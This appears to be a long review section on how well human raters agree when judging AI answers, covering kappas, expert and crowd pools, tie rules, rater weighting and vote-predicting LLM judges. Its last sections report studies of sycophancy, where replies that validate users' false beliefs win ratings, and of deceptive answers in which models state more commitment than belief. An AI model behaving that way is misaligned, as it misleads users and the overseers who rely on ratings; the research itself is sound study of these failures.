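The best-known figures are for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank the model's responses. The contractors whose rankings OpenAI used in training agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, whose rankings it did not use in training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If these were simple two-way choices, the corresponding kappas would be about 0.45 and 0.55. OpenAI had picked the first group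 with a screening test, partly for skill at spotting harmful output, and had not screened the second, so the more carefully selected raters agreed less.

Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" and compare them with the 73 percent agreement that researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries. The rates cover overall preference, so two contractors could agree on the better response without either having checked a fact. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when contractors ranked responses for training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

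Better-qualified raters have not agreed more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems, with three of them judging each of 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4 percent and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, as the rule for two-way choices predicts. All three raters chose the same report in 57.8 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

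Agreement was highest on law (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), which Lv and colleagues describe as more verifiable, and lowest on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). These figures don't establish that experts agree more where there are facts to check, because a filtering step had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. The guidelines had four criteria, alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence, but not accuracy, and they listed "hedging without substance" as a fault. The experts had also trained on practice pairs until they matched the researchers' own choices at least 80 percent of the time, which would itself bring their verdicts closer together.

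Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound for any model that learns to predict the experts' choices. That bound seems too low, because such a model tries to match the majority of three experts, which is easier than matching another individual. The share of unanimous pairs implies that the average expert sided with the majority about 86 percent of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the majority includes the expert's own vote.

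Agreement was lower again in conversations. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to compose dialogues and had AI models supply alternative replies. Five raters compared each alternative with the writer's reply for content and style, and judged whether it was reasonable at that point in the dialogue. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. That share is not directly comparable with the 57.8 percent above, since full agreement is harder to reach among five people than among three. These raters also judged each alternative against the writer's reply rather than saying which they preferred.

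### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers often prefer pairwise choices to scores because they expect raters to agree more. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from the conversations that Anthropic had collected to train its 2022 assistant. Half came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each item. In one round they scored each reply from 1 to 5. In another, the same people saw both replies together, chose one or neither, and marked how much better their choice was.

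The format made little difference to agreement. Kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 with single scores and 0.43 with comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev also converted the single scores into choices by treating the higher-scored reply as the preferred one. Two raters then agreed on 54 percent of items (kappa 0.38), compared with 59 percent (kappa 0.40) when they compared the replies directly. Both percentages are lower than those for InstructGPT, but raters here had three possible verdicts instead of two, which lowered chance agreement to about 36 percent.

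But the same person, judging the same two replies, made the same choice in both formats only 60 percent of the time. The items that caused serious disagreement also differed between formats, and Dsouza and Kovatchev measured their overlap as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An item that splits raters in a comparison is therefore not necessarily hard, and may not cause serious disagreement when they score the replies one at a time.

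They also found that dropping the most disputed items, about a tenth of the total, raised the main kappas to 0.70 and 0.72. They take this as a sign of good data, but removing disputed items will raise agreement in any dataset, whether or not the remaining verdicts are right.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brushwork and composition, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, which is 0 when the experts' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting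 type and quality.

Dsouza and Kovatchev examined single verdicts, while Zhao and colleagues first combined each expert's comparisons into a ranking of 50 paintings. On each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but scored it only once, so errors in the comparisons had far more chance to cancel out. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalized the number of judgements, which suggests that the extra judgements don't fully explain it. Their raters were also specialists with named criteria, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". Pairwise choice may well help experts rank many items without making any single choice more reliable.

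A pilot study by Subasic and colleagues may be the closer parallel for factual accuracy. Raters struggled to answer consistently when asked which of two replies was more reasonable. They tended to think that a reply either made sense or didn't, so choosing between two sensible ones added noise and lowered agreement. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about each reply. Truth is often all-or-nothing in the same way, so a rater who has to choose between two correct answers will go by something other than accuracy.

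### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that raters apply a standard consistently. Validity means that the standard captures what the study set out to measure. James stresses that reliability doesn't establish validity, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Tight deadlines can also produce it by pushing raters towards the same superficial cues.

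Agreement between raters is weak evidence of their accuracy. Suppose two raters choose between a true and a false answer, and each independently picks the true one with probability p. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6 percent, as for InstructGPT's contractors, is equally consistent with raters who are right 84 percent of the time and raters who are right 16 percent of the time.

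Agreement is a worse guide to accuracy when many raters make the same errors. In the earlier example, raters catch most errors on half of the questions and none on the other half. Two such raters agree on 74 percent of questions, about as often as the people in the published studies, but each is right on only 59 percent. On the half where they catch no errors, when they agree, it is usually on the false answer.

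Few studies measure both agreement and accuracy on factual items. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It had specialists with fact-checking experience judge whether claims in AI answers about the news were true. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for judgements of political neutrality. The difference is partly due to imbalance, as in the worked example, because about a fifth of the claims were false. If the raters also called a fifth of them false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean raw agreement of about 80 percent. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly see a legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council, and specialists could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

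Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had marked true and an LLM judge had marked false. In 60 percent of these, the judge was right or the claim was doubtful in some identifiable way. One claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Because the reviewers checked only claims the judge had marked false, 60 percent is not the specialists' overall error rate. The rules also told specialists to mark ambiguous claims true, so some of these labels followed the instructions. Still, Wilde and colleagues found real mistakes that no measure of agreement would have revealed if every specialist had made them.

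Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured accuracy directly by asking PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on subjects in which the specialists had themselves published. The researchers hid among these 143 claims whose status they already knew, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists reported high confidence but judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. They gave 56 wrong verdicts, and since only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

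Huang and colleagues thought it impractical to find several experts for every claim, so one specialist checked each, as did an AI agent built on GPT-4.1. The specialist and the agent reached the same verdict on 56 percent of the hidden claims, and in one in five of those cases both were wrong. About that many shared errors would be expected even if their mistakes were unrelated. The specialists then reviewed the agent's evidence wherever it had disagreed with them. They corrected their verdicts on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the agent had got right. The 16 claims that both had got wrong went uncorrected because only disagreements prompted a review.

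## How rater disagreement changes rankings and labels

Raters may disagree about two answers because one rater knows more or has read more carefully, because the question has two sensible readings, or because they care about different things. A coefficient such as Cohen's kappa combines disagreement from all these causes into one number. A test of truthfulness has to separate them, because hiring more raters removes some causes but not others.

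### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree for several reasons. If the question is how many electoral votes win the US presidency, a rater who knows the number will reject "250", but one who doesn't may accept it. A rater in a hurry may choose without reading to the end. If the question is only "How many votes does it take to win?", some raters will think of the popular vote. Two raters who both notice a small mistake in a long, useful answer may still disagree about whether that answer should lose the comparison.

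Adding raters averages out random variation in their judgments. The effects of missing knowledge and low effort average out only if they push raters in different directions. They don't average out if most raters who miss an error lean towards the more confident answer, as in the earlier example. Disagreement caused by ambiguous questions or differing priorities doesn't average out either. Extra raters only give a more precise estimate of how many people read the question one way, or value detail above accuracy.

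In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language tasks, Xu and Jurgens (2026) make the same distinction between random and systematic variation. Some of the variation is clearly random, since one study they cite found that raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. They also warn that on complex tasks the true experts may be outnumbered.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree in two collections of human judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned one or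 more causes to each.

| Cause (share of disputed pairs) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Most of the remaining disputes concerned refusals to answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. That is probably right for everyday requests, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and agreed only moderately with each other about those causes (kappa was just under 0.6). A rater who chose the longer answer without noticing its false date would look the same as one who prefers long answers. The "errors" row also mixes two causes, since some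 raters miss an error and others see it but consider it minor.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

If raters' priorities and knowledge differ systematically, the choice of raters could change a study's outcome. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of items. With two votes per pool, the "majority" on such an item depends entirely on how the researcher breaks the tie. Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent, or about 265 comparisons. Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum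 because unanimous items are likely to be easier.

Both pools nevertheless produced the same ranking of the six models. The rankings also matched on MT-Bench, an older benchmark with a different set of six models, even though the benchmark's authors and recruited experts differed on 30.5 percent of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5 percent.

Opposite verdicts can leave a ranking intact because they partly cancel. If the experts reverse a model's win on one question and its loss on another, its win rate stays the same. This doesn't help when the verdict on a particular answer matters, as it does when checking whether that answer is true. The raters also judged overall preference, without reference labels, so where the pools chose opposite winners, the data don't show which pool was right or whether they disagreed about a fact.

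### Why a larger ranking is less safe

A ranking may stay the same only because no two models were close enough to swap places. Jha therefore estimated how often changing the pool would change a model's position in longer rankings.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap when the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a normal curve, then

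P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. Two models 0.8 points apart have a 38 percent chance of swapping, while two models 4.3 points apart have a 5 percent chance.

Jha's six models spanned about 20 points from top to bottom. Six models spread evenly over that range are 4.0 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has about a 6 percent chance of swapping. Ten models are 2.2 points apart, which raises the chance to about 20 percent per pair, and there are nine pairs instead of five. Treating the pairs as independent, the chance that at least one of them swaps among K models is

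1 − (1 − P(swap))^(K−1)

To within rounding, this reproduces Jha's figures of 0.28 for six models, 0.86 for ten and 0.9997 for twenty.

As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the actual comparisons and recalculated both rankings. At least one model moved in 28 percent of the resamples, which matches the formula's figure for six models. That figure assumes evenly spaced models, which limits how much the match supports the formula. The actual gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With these gaps, the formula gives about 61 percent, so it may overstate the risk. Six models also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. At the low end of the usual 95 percent interval for that estimate, the chance that at least one of ten models moves falls to about 55 percent.

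The direction of the effect is much more certain than the numbers. When more models share the same range, neighbours are closer together and more pairs can swap places. Many of these swaps would be between nearly equal models, which hardly matters to a user choosing between them but does matter to a company that advertises first place.

### What ties do to a ranking

Jha also tried several ways of settling split votes. In the table, A is the first answer shown and B is the second. "A, B, tie" means that a split pool gets whichever of its two verdicts comes first in that order.

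| Rule for a split pool | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

On the same votes, the share of comparisons in which the two pools pick opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on the tie rule. The 2.5 percent figure comes from the same roughly 265 reversals as the 9.2 percent figure, because a tied pool cannot name a winner, but it is a share of all 10,461 comparisons. Only the last rule changes the ranking. The mirror-image rule leaves it unchanged, so Jha attributes the change to an imbalance in the data, where verdicts favoured B 1.78 times as often as A. Because the tie rule largely determines how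 often two pools appear to disagree, a study that reports this rate needs to state the rule as well.

It is not always clear what a rater means by calling a tie. Chatbot Arena's standard calculation treats a tie as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their scores together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of votes from the site in which 30 to 40 percent were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the scores made later votes, including later ties, slightly easier to predict. The average relative gain was 0.5 to 3 percent, depending on the rating system.

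Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones, but the gap between the two models' scores barely predicted ties. A tie may therefore mean that the question was easy enough for both models rather than that the models are equally good. A test full of easy factual questions will produce many ties and make a more accurate model look closer to its rivals than it is.

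A few votes can decide the order near the top of a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the worst case by searching for the most influential votes. They found that removing 0.003 percent of all votes could change the leading model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-Bench were less sensitive to removing votes, which they attributed to its expert raters and carefully written prompts.

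### Which raters the LLM judges resemble

Developers often justify an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people. Jha asked three such judges, two from the Qwen family and Google's Gemma 4, to compare pairs of MultiPref answers in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap matched the crowd's label on 53.8 percent of items and the experts' on 46.9 percent.

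When Jha included all items, the lean shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the uncertainty interval reached zero for two of the judges. Other choices had larger effects than the choice of pool. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' preference on 24 to 45 percent of items. When only the required reply format changed, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones 47 percent of the time.

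Jha first attributed the judge models' lean towards the crowd to noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least. The models may lean this way because developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but this hasn't been tested. Whatever the cause, agreement with "humans" depends partly on which humans a study hired, and a judge's siding with the crowd doesn't show that the crowd is right.

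### Majority labels and full vote counts

The most common way to handle disagreement is to keep the majority verdict and discard the minority votes. A vote of 13 to 12 therefore produces the same label as a vote of 25 to 0. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out that a label decided by one vote can flip when a single rater drops out. This is a concern on MT-Bench, where only 16.6 percent of answers had unanimous verdicts.

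Systems built on majority labels also lose information about rater disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. An LLM judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of the pairs with high agreement on the better answer.

If most voters share an error, the majority vote is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 AI models' answers to legal questions by majority vote and got 84.3 percent right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote missed some of these answers because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

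The alternative is to keep the full count of votes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* for requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 verdicts on each of 500 pairs of answers, and raters disagreed about many of the pairs. Scores from reward models and LLM judges matched human preferences less closely on the pairs that people disputed most. Disagreement about a metaphor is itself a finding, but if raters favour a false answer to a factual question by 18 to 7, the full count only records their error in more detail.

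### Estimating each rater's reliability

A third approach gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It needs no reference labels, because it estimates the correct answers and the raters' error rates from the same votes. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents a collection of labelled videos, describes the procedure in four steps.

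Suppose five raters decide which of two answers, A or B, is true for each of ten questions.

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4–5 | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| 6–7 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 8–9 | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| 10 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

1. Take the majority verdict as the first guess at the correct answers.
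2. Score each rater against that guess. Raters 1 and 2 match it on nine questions out of ten, and raters 3, 4 and 5 match it on six.
3. Work out the answers again with those scores as weights. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time counts for odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60 percent of the time for odds of 1.5 to 1. On question 10, the odds in favour of A are (9 × 9) / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 24, which is a probability of 96 percent. The estimate for question 10 changes from B to A, and the others stay as they were.
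4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle. In the next round, raters 1 and 2 score about 98 percent and the other three about 51 percent. The probability of A on question 10 then exceeds 99.9 percent.

This version assumes that A and B start out equally likely and gives each rater a single score. The full method estimates how common each label is and gives each rater a separate error rate for each correct label, so it can allow for a rater who approves nearly everything.

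This kind of weighting can help when raters differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters, with three labels per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7 percent of the correct labels, compared with 85.4 percent for majority vote.

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that raters make their errors independently. Suppose raters 1 and 2 always agree because both rely on the same website. Their votes should then count once, and the odds on question 10 fall from 24 to about 2.7 (9 / 3.375), a probability of 73 percent. If the website is wrong, the method has given extra weight to two misinformed raters, and the table doesn't show whether raters agree because of shared knowledge or a shared source of error.

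The result is worse when most raters share the error. Suppose four raters hold the same misconceptions on five questions out of ten and a fifth knows every answer. The four always form the majority, so they score 100 percent in step 2, while the fifth scores 50 percent. Further rounds do not change those scores, so the method treats the only expert as if they were guessing at random. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their variant, which keeps the probabilities instead of turning them back into single labels. On MT-Bench, their variant gave more stable rankings than majority vote when they left raters out at random, but stable rankings can still reflect a bias that all the raters share.

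A single score per rater is also crude, because a rater's reliability can vary from item to item. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) estimated reliability for each item in a task where raters decided whether one sentence follows from another. One rater correctly labelled 13 of the 15 items where that rater's estimated reliability was highest, but only one of the 15 where it was lowest. The method often can't be used, because it requires knowing who cast each vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's data omit this information.

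### Predicting how people will vote

Some researchers now train LLM judges to predict how people's preferences will split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen member of some population prefers answer B to answer A. If 80 percent of that population would choose B, the ideal output is 0.8.

Researchers trained two small models as judges in two ways, using about 50,000 votes for each. The first used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten votes apiece and trained the judge to state the observed share of votes. The second used 50,000 pairs with one vote apiece and rewarded the judge according to the Brier score of its prediction. One vote per pair is enough because, over many pairs, the judge gets the best expected score by stating the true share. The second method worked better. For Gemma-2-9B, it cut the mean squared error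 to 0.076, from 0.126 when the untrained model stated a probability.

The votes in this experiment came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered as randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show that a judge can learn a distribution of votes, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned the distribution among real people. In a separate test on human data, the trained Gemma judge matched the majority of three experts on 73 percent of items.

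Even a judge that predicts votes perfectly does not estimate the probability that an answer is true. Suppose the question is how many electoral votes a candidate needs to win the US presidency, and 70 percent of people choose "250" over "270" because it sounds more confident. The ideal judge gives "250" a score of 0.7, although the answer is false. This judge is calibrated in the sense that about 70 percent of people prefer the answers it scores 0.7. Its score could change if a different group voted, but the correct answer would still be 270.

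The share of raters who prefer an answer can also understate the probability that the majority is right. Under Condorcet's theorem, if raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, a large group splits about 70 to 30, but its majority is almost always right.

Li and colleagues treat questions with a verifiable answer as a special case in which everyone prefers the same response, so the share of raters preferring a given response is 0 or 1. This assumes that the raters know the answer. On JudgeBench, a set of such questions in fields including mathematics and coding, their trained Gemma judge identified the correct response 46.6 percent of the time. The score can fall below half because the test combines two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same, so learning to predict votes had not obviously harmed the Gemma judge's accuracy,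 but it had not made the judge reliable at identifying correct answers either.

Converting votes into a probability of truth requires reference labels. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) compared vote shares and the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method with known answers in 39 sets of human labels. On average, vote shares were too cautious and Dawid and Skene's probabilities were too confident. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 12 percentage points for vote shares and 14 for Dawid and Skene's method. A simple correction, fitted on items with known answers, reduced the gap to about 6 points for Dawid and Skene's method but only to about 11 for vote shares. They also prove that, under broad conditions, vote shares in a very large group match the probability of being right only if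 the raters' average accuracy is close to perfect.

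## Experiments on raters' response to confident and hedged answers

A rater may choose an answer for its accuracy or for its tone, and the vote doesn't show which. Researchers can separate the two by varying how certain an answer sounds and checking its accuracy themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), and knew of no earlier work that had tested how sounding certain affects evaluations of language models.

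### Changing the tone of an answer

In their first experiment, the researchers examined what overall quality scores reflect. They used 900 texts, some by four language models and some by people, that summarised news, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers used separate groups because checking for errors changes how people score quality. When the error-checkers also gave quality scores, those scores matched the errors more closely. Raters saw two texts at a time but scored each one separately, so these were not pairwise choices.

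Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94). Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. The error-checkers had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took them less than three minutes.

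Hosking and colleagues also included texts that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor impression of a text had evidently affected how accurate they judged it to be.

The second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it well. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. The models produced 1,500 answers, and a third group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed how assertive the answers sounded. For each type of error, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true rate. The table gives the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

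| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

When the three styles were ranked by the number of errors found, the crowdworkers' order was the reverse of the researchers'. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

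The last column is a rough guide to d, the chance that a rater notices an error, which the earlier examples set at 0.3. It probably understates how often individual crowdworkers noticed errors, because it combines four verdicts per answer and doesn't count an error that only one of the four spotted. If the four worked independently and raised no false alarms, each caught about 18 percent of the errors in authoritative answers, 30 percent in ordinary ones and 55 percent in cautious ones. With d at 0.18, a true but hedged answer beats a confident false one only if fewer than 61 percent of the raters who miss the error choose the confident answer, a percentage the experiment did not measure.

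The weak point is the reference labels, which the researchers supplied themselves, knowing the hypothesis. They concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The 300 checked answers covered five styles, so the three percentages in the researchers' column come from only about 6, 12 and 14 errors. Chance could explain why the researchers found more errors in authoritative answers than in cautious ones, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

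Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues say that the direction of cause is hard to determine, since good answers may sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide a little evidence on this, because answers written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher and those written to sound cautious scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model that had been told to sound cautious said it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could fairly mark that answer down without disliking hedging.

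Applying these results to pairwise comparison also means assuming that people choose the reply they scored higher, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found that they do not always do so.

### Persuasive falsehoods and a user's mistaken beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, worked with pairwise choices directly. Sycophancy is the habit of seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They had GPT-4 judge which reply in each pair showed more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, authoritative or polite. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

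P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ α_i φ_i))

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A shows more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight α_i measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the gap between two scores. It predicted 71.3 percent of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

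Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply won, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No feature alone moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, but a reply with three advantages, each worth a 56 percent chance by itself, would win about 67 percent of the time. The truthfulness result needs some caution because the truthfulness labels came from GPT-4 in 2023.

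Sharma and colleagues also tested whether non-experts can tell a persuasive true reply from a persuasive false one. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. To make the false reply as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then chose between the replies in each pair, without access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false replies were not flattering them.

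Crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The paper's preference model chose the false reply over a bare correction 95 percent of the time, and over an explained correction 45 percent of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

Doubtful labels may explain some of the crowdworkers' decline on hard items. The researchers ranked a misconception as harder if another model, Claude 2, rated it more likely to be true, so arguable statements will have ended up among the hard items. One of them is that centrifugal force acts outwards on rotating objects, which is a standard description if the observer rotates too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, and recommend using a larger, more thoroughly checked set.

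### Later tests of the sycophancy finding

Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels on about 92 percent of test items. They applied it to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by raters in five countries.

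| Dataset | Chosen reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When one reply was more validating than the other, raters chose it about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. The preference is in the same direction as the original finding, but it is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found significant but small differences of the same kind in four datasets.

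Raters' preference for agreement came partly from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. This weakens the case that raters simply like agreement, although Sharma and colleagues had partly accounted for such cases by including truthfulness as a separate feature.

Invalid claims give a sharper test, and the results for them differ between datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less validating reply. Unlike factual claims, these give raters no clear answer to look for. On factual claims that experts dispute, the gaps were 7.8 points for Chatbot Arena, 9.8 for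 Anthropic's data and 1.1 for Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its choices partly explains this. Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they often judge replies to their own claims. Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to play a user, and Community Alignment set out to study differences in values. How much raters reward agreement seems to depend heavily on whose claim the reply addresses and what the project asks them to judge.

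### Choosing between two deceptive answers

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked readers to compare two misleading answers. They defined an answer as deceptive if it systematically misleads to serve some goal other than informing the user, and used an AI monitor to identify such answers. The models also rated their own answers on "belief" (how likely the answer was to be correct) and "commitment" (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). When deceiving, models often reported more commitment than belief.

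The readers were student volunteers from computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and political science. After two tutorials, they saw a prompt with two answers in random order, without the models' names or ratings. One answer came from Qwen3-32B and the other from a version of it that the researchers had trained further to favour unethical options. They then answered the question "Which response is more likely to influence your own thinking or decision?" They could also say that both were equally convincing.

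Fifteen people gave 64 verdicts on 60 pairs of answers. In 13 verdicts, the two answers had equal commitment, and in four more, the reader called them equally convincing. In the remaining 47, readers picked the answer with higher commitment 37 times, which Asad and colleagues report as 78 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is 64 to 89 percent, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 47 choices as independent when the same few people made several each.

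Asad and colleagues caution that this is an association and does not separate the effect of commitment from the effects of the answers' other properties. For example, the extra training raised reported commitment, so the retrained version of the model will often have written the higher-commitment answer, and readers may have liked something else about its writing.

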